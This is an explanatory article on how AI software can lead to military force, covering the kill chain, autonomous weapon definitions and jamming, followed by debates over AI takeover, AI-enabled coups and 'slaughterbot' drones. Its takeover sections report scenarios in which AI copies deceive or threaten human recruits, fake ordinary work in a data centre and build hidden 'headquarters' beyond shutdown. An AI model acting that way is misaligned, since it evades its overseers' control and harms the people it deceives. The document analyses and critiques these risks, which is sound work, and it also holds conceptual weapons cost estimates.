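# How AI software can lead to physical military force, including through autonomous weapons

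## The steps between a computer program and the use of force

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Simple versions, such as the landmine, are old. Newer ones carry cameras and image-recognition software, and governments have discussed limits on them in Geneva for more than a decade, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Autonomous weapons are the best-known way for artificial intelligence (AI) to lead to military force, but AI software can also drive an ordinary robot or vehicle, interfere with the computers that run a power grid or a ship, or advise officers who then order a strike.

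In all of these cases the AI model is a program, which cannot fire, crash or explode anything unless something connects its calculations to the physical world. That connection differs a good deal from case to case, as do the points at which a person can step in or a broken radio link can stop the attack.

### What a program needs before it can do physical harm

Five things have to be in place:

1. Sensor data. A program has no information about a truck on a road unless a camera, a radar, a heat sensor or a person at a keyboard supplies it.
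2. A decision. In a machine this can be as plain as a threshold: if the camera image matches a stored image closely enough, send the signal to fire.
3. A channel for the command. This may be a few centimetres of wire inside a missile or a satellite link across an ocean. It may also be a person who reads a screen and picks up a telephone.
4. An actuator, the part of a machine that turns a signal into movement or force, such as a motor, a valve or a detonator.
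5. Energy or explosive. The signal to a detonator is tiny, and nearly all of the damage comes from the charge behind it.

A landmine has all five steps but no computer. The weight of a foot or wheel serves as the sensor reading, and the stiffness of the firing mechanism sets the threshold. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the laws of war, therefore counts mines as "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). So a weapon can be autonomous without AI. A language model, meaning an AI model trained on text that can write, plan, code and call other software, is nearly the opposite. It can produce decisions in a data centre, but it has no camera, motor or explosive until someone connects it to them.

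### The kill chain

Militaries divide an attack into steps and call the sequence the kill chain. The Mitchell Institute (2023), a US research body for air and space power, lists six: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The list goes back to a 1996 speech by General Ronald Fogleman, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, who predicted that the first four steps would soon be possible against "anything that moves on the surface of the Earth". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000), the line became an unofficial Air Force slogan, and "engage" and "assess" were added later.

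Suppose a truck is carrying ammunition to the front. Finding it means noticing it in drone video, a satellite image or an intercepted message. Fixing it means working out exactly where it is, and tracking it means keeping it in view while it moves, until someone strikes it or gives up. At some point, a person or software also has to identify the truck by establishing that it carries ammunition rather than, for example, bread. The next step, which the military calls "target", is deciding whether to attack the truck and with which weapon. Engaging the truck means striking it, and assessing means checking what the strike did. If the truck is still moving, the sequence starts again.

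Most of these steps are about information, and only "engage" needs the actuator and the explosive. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) recounts a case from the invasion of Iraq in which the steps before the attack took most of an hour. At about 2 p.m. on April 7, 2003, someone reported seeing Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood. At 2:48 a B-1 bomber changed course to attack, and by 3 p.m. there was a large crater. Faster software could shorten the part of the chain before the aircraft turned, which took about 48 of the 60 minutes, but speed would not have made the sighting more reliable. Saddam Hussein survived, and US troops captured him that December.

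Software can take over only one step, so saying that a strike "used AI" tells a reader very little. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the whole debate on military AI for this vagueness. It argues that people should name the particular system and its task, because an objection to software that sorts intelligence may not apply to software that steers a missile.

### Autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and decision support

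The ICRC defines autonomous weapon systems as those that, once activated, "can select and engage one or more targets without further human intervention". Here, to "engage" a target means to apply force to it. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) uses nearly the same wording, with "operator" in place of "human". Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the standard view and report that Human Rights Watch and many states and scholars also hold it. In 2026, a UN expert group agreed on similar language, but only for lethal systems.

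The scope of the standard definition is still disputed. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favours modest changes.

An autonomous weapon selects its target using a target profile, a stored description such as the shape, heat or radar signature of a type of military vehicle. It strikes when its sensors detect something that matches the profile, so the person who switched it on does not know which object it will hit, or exactly when and where. The ICRC lists several weapons already in service that work this way or have a mode that does: guns that shoot down missiles close to a ship, protection systems on vehicles, and certain loitering munitions, which are drones that circle over an area before diving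 on a target. Armed forces have mostly used autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians.

A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected, but software may detect and track candidates, time the shot, or steer the weapon through its final approach. The category includes "fire and forget" missiles, which need no guidance from the crew after launch. Some of these missiles find their target only after launch, and the Department of Defense still counts them as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that make it likely that only the intended target is in the missile's field of view.

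Under the directive, an operator may also select a group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but "any tank of this model" does not count as a selected target. The same drone with the same software could therefore fall into either category, depending on the instruction.

Decision-support systems are programs that find, rank or recommend targets or actions and leave the decision to a person. Wood and colleagues trace them to the 1970s, when programmers wrote the decision rules by hand. Developers now train them on data. MetaConstellation, a current example from the US company Palantir, merges satellite, radar, acoustic and ship-tracking data with social media posts, identifies objects such as vehicles and, according to Palantir, accepts questions in plain English. The output is an alert, a list or a paragraph on a screen. The ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons excludes decision-support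 systems, as well as software that only navigates or only locks on to a target defined in advance.

### In, on and out of the loop

Officials and journalists often prefer to classify systems by the human's role instead. With a human in the loop, the weapon does not fire until a person acts. With a human on the loop, the machine proceeds while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, it needs nobody after activation. *Warfare* (2026), a reference-work entry on AI in armed conflict, illustrates "in" with a pistol, "on" with a car's cruise control, and "out" with a sentry gun that shoots at anything moving in its area. The entry describes the difference between "on" and "out" as one of degree, because a commander can also switch the sentry gun off.

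These are not agreed legal categories, as the news magazine Outlook India notes, and writers apply them differently. *Warfare* classes a self-aiming rifle as on the loop, even though its user selects the target. Under Directive 3000.09 that would make the rifle semi-autonomous, and many would call it in the loop. *Warfare* classes the US Navy's Phalanx, a gun that shoots down incoming missiles, as out of the loop. The ICRC describes guns of that type as human-supervised, with an operator who can cancel the attack. Both descriptions are fair, because the operator can stop the gun but has very little time to do so. In US terms, a supervised weapon of this kind is still autonomous.

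The vocabulary still matters in policy. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. Bloomberg's account, published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, contrasts present practice, in which humans initiate actions, with future systems in which AI initiates them and humans monitor. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions", a phrase that doesn't specify which decisions are critical.

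### Cloud, edge and jamming

A remotely piloted drone sends video to its operator by radio and receives commands the same way. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande call this link the "tether" in *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Hills, distance and the curve of the Earth can break the link, and so can jamming, which is radio interference that cuts a drone off from its operator or from satellite navigation. Most drones then fall or drift off course.

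The place where an AI model runs can matter as much as its ability. A cloud model runs in a distant data centre, while an edge model runs on a computer inside the weapon or vehicle. If a cloud model is steering a drone and the enemy jams the link, the commands stop arriving, just as a human pilot's would. An edge model keeps steering because the camera, chip and motors are all on the drone. But a computer that fits in a small drone and runs off its battery can handle only smaller models, such as those for image recognition, and not the largest language models. Investigators found one such computer, an Nvidia Jetson Orin, in the wreck of a Russian drone that struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, in July 2026, according to Outlook India.

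Jamming the drone has much less effect on the early part of the kill chain. A model that searches satellite images for trucks needs no link to a weapon in flight and can run in a data centre on another continent. Bondar and Mande therefore separate autonomy on the drone from the software layer above it, which merges intelligence, assigns tasks and tracks whose drone is where. Their main example is Ukraine's Delta system.

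They find that nobody has yet fielded a drone with end-to-end autonomy, where a crew states a goal and the machine plans the route, finds the target and chooses how to strike. The definition of an autonomous weapon requires much less, only that the weapon itself select and engage targets. A drone that navigates by camera because it has lost its satellite signal may still wait for a person to choose the target, so resistance to jamming does not by itself make a drone an autonomous weapon.

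### Four routes from software to force

Software can use force most directly by controlling a robot or vehicle. A drone, boat or wheeled machine already has sensors, motors and a power supply, and software that operates it can ram it into something or use any weapon its owner has fitted.

With autonomous weapons, the manufacturer has built all five elements into one object. The last thing a person has to do is activate it.

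A third route is through cyber-physical systems, in which computers control physical equipment such as power grids, pipelines or ships. An attacker's software reaches the equipment over a network and sends commands that it carries out. The damage comes from the target's own actuators and energy, so an attacker can use a valve and the pressure behind it instead of a bomb.

Software can also lead to force through human decision chains. The software produces advice, someone acts on it, and people carry out every physical step, using weapons that may contain no AI.

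The definitions of an autonomous weapon cover only some of the routes from software to force. Directive 3000.09 does not apply to cyberspace capabilities or unarmed platforms, and the ICRC's definition excludes decision support. The routes also combine in practice, as when an officer accepts a software recommendation and sends a self-guiding drone to carry it out.

### One strike, four ways

In the remotely piloted version of the ammunition truck example, a crew spots the truck on drone video, a commander approves the attack, and a pilot flies a small explosive drone into it. According to CSIS, a single first-person-view drone takes three to six people to operate, including an engineer for the payload and someone who watches the sensor and jamming displays. If the enemy jams the pilot's link to the drone in the last few hundred metres, the drone will probably miss.

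Last-mile autonomy is software that steers a drone through the final stretch to a target a person has already chosen. The pilot marks a target, such as a truck, on the screen. The onboard computer then keeps the truck in the centre of the image and flies towards it, so jamming the pilot's radio link no longer stops the drone. The weapon is semi-autonomous because a person chose the target. Outlook India reports that Ukraine's defence ministry described a similar division of labour in June 2026 for drones that intercept other drones, in which the operator selects the target and gives the order, and the system does the rest.

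In the autonomous version, the crew loads a target profile for military trucks, sets an area and a time limit, and launches the drone. It circles over the road and dives at a vehicle that matches the profile. People chose the road, the time and the profile, but not the specific vehicle to attack. If a similarly shaped civilian truck comes by first, the drone may hit that instead.

In the last version, a program combines satellite images and radar data, flags the truck as a likely ammunition carrier, ranks it above other candidates and proposes an artillery battery within range. An officer accepts the proposal, and the battery fires ordinary shells. The officer makes the final decision, but from a list that the software drew up. The known hazard is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough.

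| Step | Remotely piloted drone | Last-mile autonomy | Autonomous weapon | Software recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Crew | Crew | Onboard software | Software |
| Fix | Crew | Crew | Onboard software | Software |
| Track | Pilot | Pilot, then onboard software | Onboard software | Software |
| Target | Commander | Commander | Onboard software, within limits the crew set | Officer, from the software's list |
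| Engage | Pilot | Onboard software | Onboard software | Gun crew |
| Assess | Crew | Crew, if another drone is watching | Crew, if another drone is watching | Analysts |

With last-mile autonomy, the crew found and chose the truck themselves, whereas the artillery officer may never have heard of it before the software put it on the list, even though an artillery shell looks less like a killer robot. The "target" row determines whether a weapon has last-mile autonomy or is fully autonomous, and the difference can be a matter of settings. The Department of Defense expects some weapons to have both modes. An investigator who found a camera and a chip in the wreckage could not tell from those alone which mode was on.

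## Arguments over whether AI without a body could command force

People who hear warnings about AI often reply that a computer has no arms or legs. *Memetic Judo #2*, an online post that collects answers to this objection, gives a typical version of it: an AI can only affect things on the internet unless somebody puts it inside a robot, and it probably would not turn on people anyway, because it needs them to maintain its servers and power supply. Others add that people could just switch the computer off.

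Both sides agree that a program has no body, but they disagree about whether this would prevent it from commanding force. The argument that it would rests on three assumptions: that something without a body cannot get people or machines to use force on its behalf, that people would notice any attempt and stop it in time, and that an AI system that escaped human control would still need human labour, so it would harm itself by defeating humans.

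### Force without fighting

*Memetic Judo #2* credits Karl von Wendt with the short reply that a dictator could not invade a country on his own either. He orders other people to fight. Of the five things that physical harm requires, he supplies only the decision and perhaps the means of communicating it.

The comparison with dictators is a good answer to the claim that commanding force takes a body, but it doesn't show that anyone would obey an AI system. A dictator usually starts with the support of a party or a regiment, and his soldiers obey partly because each of them expects the others to. An AI system would start with neither a party nor a regiment, so anyone who expects it to overpower people has to explain why people would obey it, or what would replace their obedience.

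In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that an AI without a body could command force through extreme abilities, which he calls "cognitive superpowers". As Karnofsky summarizes it in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), such a system could do the research to build a better version of itself, break into software all over the world, manipulate people and get rich quickly. It could make plans that no human would think of, and avoid trying anything that humans might detect. It could also invent weapons that are cheap and quick to build but powerful enough to defeat armies.

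Lacking a body would be a small handicap for a system that could out-plan every government on Earth or invent decisive weapons through desk research alone. But the argument depends almost entirely on the assumption that a machine could do such things, and it provides no new reason to believe that.

### Hundreds of millions of remote workers

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wanted an argument that would hold even if AI never became much smarter than people. He imagined AI systems that could do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do. He set aside why they would attack anyone, assumed that they wanted to and would work together, and considered whether they could win.

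Using numbers from a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he assumes that training the first such system takes 10^30 arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. With the same amount of computing as training took, the developer could run the system for 10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, enough to run about 300 million copies for a year each. These copies would outnumber the US armed forces, including reserves, by more than 100 to 1, and would equal 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population.

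The calculation assumes that the developer still has the computers, or the money to rent them, after training. Both inputs are rough, and a tenfold change in either changes the number of copies tenfold.

The rest of the argument is about how this workforce of AI copies could gain military force. The copies could earn money by trading or doing research, and spend it on renting more computers to run more copies. They could recruit people by deceiving or threatening them, or by honestly promising good treatment once AI was in charge. These recruits would rent servers and buy land in their own names, so the authorities would see only human owners.

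The land and servers would give the AI systems a place to operate that nobody could easily switch off, which Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters". A company's own data centre might also work, if the AI copies running there faked the signs of ordinary work. From a headquarters, the AI systems could design weapons, run factories, hack other people's equipment, and operate robots and drones remotely. Karnofsky expects that companies and armed forces would already have put AI in charge of many such machines by then. Eventually the headquarters would be dangerous enough that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

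In his view, keeping AI scarce would not remove the problem. If plenty of computers could run human-level AI but few people used them for it, a single escaped copy could recruit a few helpers, rent computers and multiply, with little competition for the computing power.

Karnofsky compares AI systems without bodies to a hypothetical population of highly skilled people, huge and growing fast, who live on another planet and are trying to bring down civilization using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about those people, and therefore about such AI systems too.

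The comparison to people on another planet counters the idea that an enemy who cannot touch us is harmless. But those people have their own power stations, which nobody on Earth can turn off, while AI systems run in buildings on Earth that human technicians power and repair. The comparison therefore does not address the parts of the objection about shutdown and maintenance.

Evidence could show whether most of Karnofsky's premises are true, but much of that evidence does not exist yet.

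| Premise | What kind of claim it is |
|---|---|
| AI systems want to overpower people | Assumed for the sake of argument |
| They can do any job that a person can do remotely | Empirical, and testable on each new model |
| A developer can run hundreds of millions of copies | Arithmetic, from empirical estimates of computing costs |
| The copies work with each other and against people | Empirical, about the behaviour of future systems |
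| They can get money, helpers and property without anyone stopping them | Empirical, and partly observable now |
| With these they can build or take over enough force to win | A forecast that depends on facts about factories, time and war |

### Takeover, handover and coup

Writers on this subject often run together three claims that need different evidence.

In a takeover, AI systems seize military force against the wishes of everyone who might stop them. Bostrom and Karnofsky argue that this could happen. It is the hardest case for the AI, which has to acquire each server, ally and weapon without provoking a response it cannot survive.

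In a handover, people give AI systems control of weapons and industry because doing so is useful. *Stuxnet, not Skynet* describes a scenario that is mostly a handover. The post is named after a computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment and the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films. In the scenario, companies deploy robots because they are profitable, and Russia, China and the United States then adopt them for their economies and armed forces, under pressure from a war that the AI has engineered. The post argues that killing people would be comparatively easy for a hostile AI once it had automated the economy. Automating the economy would be the hard part, since an AI that killed everyone too early would be left with mines and power stations that nobody could run.

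A commenter replied that this concedes the argument, because if the danger arises only once AI controls robot factories and armed drones, governments can regulate those and need not worry about intelligence itself. The journalist Timothy B. Lee takes a similar position in a discussion on his newsletter, Understanding AI. He finds it plausible that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them, and he concludes that they should keep it away from weapons and other key infrastructure. The two sides mostly agree about what AI could do if it were given such control, but they disagree about whether governments and companies would hold back while a rival gained an advantage by going ahead.

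A handover gives AI the means to use force, but a person or the AI itself still has to misuse them. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group of people uses obedient AI to command force and take over a country. The AI needs no goals of its own. This could happen even if researchers fully solved alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, because the systems would be doing what the group wanted.

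A coup carried out with AI could also turn into a takeover by the AI. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter pointed out that people who seize power with AI have to trust it with that power and can't easily use other people to keep it in check. A system with hidden goals would then be well placed to pursue them.

### Soldiers who can refuse

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes the fullest case about coups. It was published by Forethought, a research institute that studies the transition to advanced AI. The report begins with the point that every ruler so far, even a dictator, has depended on other people. Soldiers must be willing to fire, officials to carry out instructions, and workers to keep the economy going. Any of them can refuse, and the report treats this as one of the main checks on power in history.

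One of their examples is the "Saturday Night Massacre" of October 1973, when President Richard Nixon ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy resigned rather than carry out the order, and a third official then did so. The refusals did not prevent the dismissal, but they made the order a public scandal, and Nixon left office the following August.

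Refusal matters even more with soldiers, but their decisions depend on more than whether they support the coup. Davidson explains why in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. According to Singh, few soldiers want to fight their own comrades, so most try to be on whichever side will win. Plotters succeed if they can convince the armed forces that the coup has already succeeded, which is why they capture radio stations. Another common tactic is to assemble the senior commanders, announce that everyone present supports the coup, and wait to see whether anybody objects.

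A minority can therefore win. In Davidson's example, a plotter with a tenth of the army storms the right buildings and silences the main commanders. Most of the other soldiers might prefer the old government, but none of them knows how many others agree, and asking is dangerous.

In an established democracy, this mechanism usually works against plotters. American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect other soldiers to be too, so a general or president would find it very hard to start a coup. Davidson adds that President Trump ran into friction with the military when he sought its help against certain protests.

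Robots that fully replaced soldiers would remove this obstacle. Their loyalty would depend on how someone had programmed them, and Davidson thinks that current US law might allow programming them simply to obey the president. Forethought describes four ways in which one person or a small group could end up in command of such an army:

- The armed forces openly build the robots to put one leader's orders first.
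- A developer secretly makes them loyal to someone outside the chain of command.
- Someone with far better hacking tools than anyone else takes control of them.
- A company or official with automated factories builds a new force in secret.

A plotter would not need to control the whole force. In Davidson's example, the 10% of robots secretly loyal to a plotter would be enough if the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

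Automation could also weaken resistance after a coup. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular that it handed power back to a more democratic one, because it could not run the country without people's cooperation. A ruler who could replace strikers and officials with AI would need much less cooperation.

The historical record supports part of this argument. *AI-Enabled Coups* counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, all of them with human soldiers who could have refused. Human armies are therefore a poor safeguard in many countries, and automation would remove the most protection in stable democracies, where soldiers do tend to refuse. The argument also depends on machines much more capable than today's, and *AI-Enabled Coups* says explicitly that it is about future systems. Today, even a small piloted drone needs a crew, and each member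 can refuse to take part.

Proposed safeguards would prevent any one person from commanding enough military AI for a coup and require several officials to approve large operations. Armies would buy from several suppliers whose systems do not all come from one AI developer. Autonomous weapons would have an off-switch that works independently of the AI model.

They also want military AI to refuse illegal orders, which would restore something like the soldier's choice, but this is difficult. In a constitutional crisis, officials disagree about which orders are legal, and commanders may not want that judgment built into their weapons. A machine able to refuse orders can also refuse a lawful one by mistake. People who worry mainly about AI takeover might find such a refusal as alarming as blind obedience.

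### Who would keep the machines running

A coup leader with an AI army would still have human workers, willing or not, but AI systems trying to get rid of people would have to replace their labour. The most detailed debate about how soon AI could do this is between Ajeya Cotra, who now works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, and Timothy B. Lee. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, by Cotra and Lee, discusses what Cotra calls "self-sufficient AI", meaning AI that could maintain its own power plants, mines, chip factories and robots, and keep growing, if every human died.

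Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee thinks it has less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years and a 10 or 20% chance of never happening, with a median guess of 50 years. Much of the disagreement is about robots. Cotra believes software is the main thing holding them back, and it is improving quickly. Lee thinks the hardware is a serious problem too. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it, and a human body can work for decades and repair itself. Even with very good software, a robot would be of little use if its elbow motor wore out after a week.

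Lee and Cotra also disagree about unwritten knowledge. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left behind the machines and textbooks, it could take the rest of humanity decades to restart the chip factories. His reason is that thousands of people in Taiwan know how to handle particular machines and have never written it all down. Cotra expects companies to train AI on this kind of work because it is profitable, and she thinks a sufficiently capable system could work out the rest by trial and error.

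In their conversation, Cotra says that manufacturers are making thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, and uses 10,000 a year as a working figure. If output started there and doubled every year, it would take a little over 13 years to reach 100 million a year. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a prototype with all the relevant human abilities to between 100 million and a billion affordable, repairable robots, and he thinks the prototype is still a long way off.

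These figures are more relevant to replacing the workforce than to fighting. Weapons do not need hands to operate them, and factories already make far more cheap drones than humanoid robots.

Cotra guesses that the present AI population depends on tens of millions of people. She wants someone to map the whole supply chain and track how that number falls, because she thinks the crucial threshold is well above zero. If AI needed only a few thousand or a few hundred people, it might be able to coerce or recruit them. Lee doubts that the number could fall that far without robots that match people, because someone would still have to be at a particular mine in Chile to do the 1% of the job the robot can't do, and the same is true of telephone poles and crawl spaces everywhere.

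AI's dependence on human labour is a strong objection to the idea that it could soon exterminate people and carry on without them, but a much weaker objection to the idea that it could command force. Armies depend on civilians for food and fuel and can still conquer them. A hostile AI that already commanded force could likewise use it to keep people working.

### How a hidden army would get built

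Lee's reply to Karnofsky concerns that last condition. Lee supposes that an AI system has a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers, and asks what it would do next.

An AI without a body could not simply start building robot factories. Almost everywhere in the developed world, a large factory needs a permit, and local officials will want to meet the chief executive and find out what the factory is for. Workers would also realise what they were making, and some would report it. On a remote island the AI would have no neighbours, but it would first have to build ports and airports, and the US government would probably notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops in many countries might produce plenty of small arms, but Lee thinks a global war would require heavier equipment. He expects governments to stop any such project long before it became a global threat.

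The human allies Karnofsky describes could help by applying for the permits and meeting the officials, but they would not make the construction faster or the factory smaller. Lee admits that a superintelligent system might think of something he cannot.

Other commenters suggested ways to use machinery that already exists. One imagined a hostile AI in an Amazon warehouse sending out swarms of toy drones, and another AI inside Google Maps causing traffic jams. Lee called these good examples but could not see how they would add up to taking over the world. They show that software can already direct many people who don't know what it is doing, which is useful for sabotage but far from enough to hold territory.

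Physical experiments also limit how much fast thinking can achieve, because they take time. Another discussion on Understanding AI uses the example of a new rocket. A million AI workers thinking 100 times as fast as people could produce designs, but engineers find out whether an engine works by firing it, and faster thinking does not shorten that test. Better simulations reduce the number of tests, by an amount that has to be measured for each technology. Drones that resemble existing ones would need far fewer tests than a completely new kind of weapon.

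The obstacles that Lee describes apply mainly to a force built from nothing. In Forethought's scenario of a secret build-up, a company has already automated its own industry and has an innocent reason to own factories and robots. Its chief executive then orders that they be used to make drones. If people had already built the factories and handed them over to an AI, it would not need to get planning permission for them.

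### Paying people to be the hands

Until robots improve, an AI system can try hiring people for physical tasks. RentAHuman, a website built by its founder, the software engineer Alexander Liteplo, has offered this service since February 2026. AI agents, meaning programs that carry out tasks on their own, can use it to search for people by location and skill, give them instructions and pay them in cryptocurrency.

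The recorded jobs are harmless and sometimes silly. According to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*, one agent offered $100 to anyone who would stand in a crowded place with a sign saying that an AI had paid them to hold it. Another job was to collect a package from a post office. The Decoder thought the platform was probably a gimmick.

The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks* reported that, early on, Rent-a-Human claimed more than 81,000 registered workers and about 80 active AI agents, or roughly a thousand workers per agent. Qazinform's *AI now hires humans for physical world tasks* added that some jobs attracted several applicants but nobody completed them, and that people, rather than AI agents, still seemed to be setting up or testing many of the tasks.

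The number of profiles on the site has since grown, and in December 2026 RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* advertised more than 787,000. These are sign-ups rather than completed jobs, and the page is now addressed to human customers as well as AI agents. In October, Parolari (2026) also found, in *La inteligencia artificial llevaba años amenazando con quitarnos el trabajo*, that the platform worked but that its figures were less impressive than its premise.

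Software can now pay people to do physical tasks, and many people are willing to sign up. This supports a small part of Karnofsky's premise about human allies, but it is not evidence that people would knowingly help an AI system prepare an attack. It is harder to rule out a case in which each person does an innocent-looking part of the work, such as collecting a package, and never learns what it is for.

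### Switching it off, and rival systems

A government or company that controls the computers running an AI model can switch the model off quickly. In 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for every customer within hours, according to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*.

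This tested in practice whether a company can withdraw a widely used model, and the withdrawal went smoothly. But Anthropic knew where the models were running and chose to comply, and nothing suggests that the models resisted. Karnofsky's argument is about copies on servers that the authorities have not found or whose owners refuse to cooperate. An order to the developer also could not switch off an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download.

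Shutting down an AI system is also disruptive, and becomes more so as people rely on AI for more things. A company can withdraw a chatbot in an afternoon, but an army that used AI to run its air defences would have to consider what the enemy might do while the system was off. In a coup, the plotters might be the people with the authority to shut the AI down.

If many companies and governments have capable AI, some of those systems could help defend against the others. Karnofsky accepts this as a reasonable answer to many frightening stories about military technology, but he thinks it fails if the AI systems have more in common with each other than with people and are willing to cooperate, because then only the total number of AIs relative to humans matters. That is a large assumption, since systems from competing developers might have conflicting goals, though they might also resemble each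 other because their developers used similar methods.

Forethought treats rival AI developers as one of the best protections against coups, because they can check each other's systems and no single leader has all the most capable ones. It is therefore wary of proposals to merge AI development into one government project. But rivals help only if they are independent. Ten drone makers that all used the same secretly disloyal model to design their products would offer little more safety than one.

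### The pace of institutions

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that capable AI would spread as fast as these scenarios require in areas where mistakes are most dangerous. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that organisations there adopt AI decades after its invention. Many still use simple statistical models because people can understand them and anticipate how they will fail.

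They give the example of a tool from the medical software company Epic, meant to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Experiences like this make institutions cautious, which gives them time to add safeguards.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They still argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on what AI can do.

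If they are right, handovers and coups are further away than the technology alone would suggest, because both require armed forces to adopt the machines first. Forethought agrees that militaries are cautious by default, but expects competition between countries to push them to automate, and war or the threat of war to make them skip safeguards. Unlike most hospitals, a military that waits ten years to adopt a new tool could lose territory to a rival that adopted it sooner.

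## The argument that software makes killing scalable, and its critics

The takeover and coup scenarios depend on AI that can replace soldiers or whole workforces. Another warning is about much simpler software that can fly a small drone and recognise a person. This warning's best-known advocates are Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Aguirre helped to found. They argue that with such software, each weapon no longer needs its own operator, so a few people could kill as many as a nuclear bomb does.

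### More weapons without more soldiers

A government that buys twice as many rifles needs twice as many soldiers to fire them. Jones (2021), in *10 Reasons Why Autonomous Weapons Must be Stopped*, argues that autonomous weapons remove this requirement, because the harm then depends only on how many weapons someone owns. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021), Russell compares this to Google, which handles more searches by buying more computers. In computing, such a service is called "scalable", and Russell calls the military version "scalable death".

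Russell and the institute dramatised the idea in *Slaughterbots*, an eight-minute film released in November 2017. Palm-sized drones use face recognition to find people and kill them with a small explosive charge to the head. A salesman claims that a $25 million order buys enough drones to kill half a city, and unknown attackers later use them against politicians and students. The drones are all computer-generated, but the charge is realistic. In 2018 a Swiss government drone centre fired a 3-gram charge at a model head and concluded that a person would have very little chance of surviving.

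Russell, Aguirre and colleagues (2018) call scalability an "inescapable logical consequence of autonomy" in *Why You Should Fear 'Slaughterbots'*. Autonomous drones do allow a bigger attack without more pilots. But people still have to build, ship, charge, arm and launch the drones, and a bigger attack requires more of this work unless machines do it too.

Scale also multiplies mistakes. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone swarms and appeared on the podcast with Russell, points out that even a very low error rate produces many errors across 10,000 drones. If the drones share information, one drone's mistake can spread to all of them.

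### Aguirre's definition

Aguirre set out the argument at length in a 2020 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two sites where people debate large-scale risks. He first limits the subject to systems that have both some form of AI and physical armaments. This excludes cyberweapons and AI that helps people with strategy or with identifying targets.

The objection that a program has no body therefore doesn't apply to his argument, because every weapon he counts has one. The definition also leaves out two of the four routes from software to force, so the essay doesn't support claims about hacked power stations or officers who follow a machine's advice.

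Of the remaining weapons, Aguirre worries most about those that attack people. He worries less about weapons aimed at crewed military vehicles, and he does not think an agreement should generally prohibit automated defences against missiles. He counts some anti-personnel weapons as weapons of mass destruction because one person could use them to kill many others with very little organisational support.

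He also writes that this class of weapon "evolves on software rather than hardware timescale", which could wipe out advantages that the major powers spent decades building. This is only partly right, because an update can improve target recognition in a million drones overnight but can't give them larger batteries or more explosive.

### The $400 estimate

Aguirre assumes that factories could make small killer drones for about $100 each, that half of them would succeed, and that delivery would double the cost. Each death would then take two drones and cost $400, so killing 100,000 people would take 200,000 drones and $40 million. For comparison, he cites an estimate that a 100-kiloton nuclear bomb on downtown San Francisco would kill 200,000 people. A nuclear warhead costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, after billions in development.

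It helps to split his success rate into two parts, because defences affect only one of them:

cost per death = (price × delivery factor) ÷ (share that get past defences × share of those that kill)

With Aguirre's numbers, this is ($100 × 2) ÷ (1 × 0.5) = $400.

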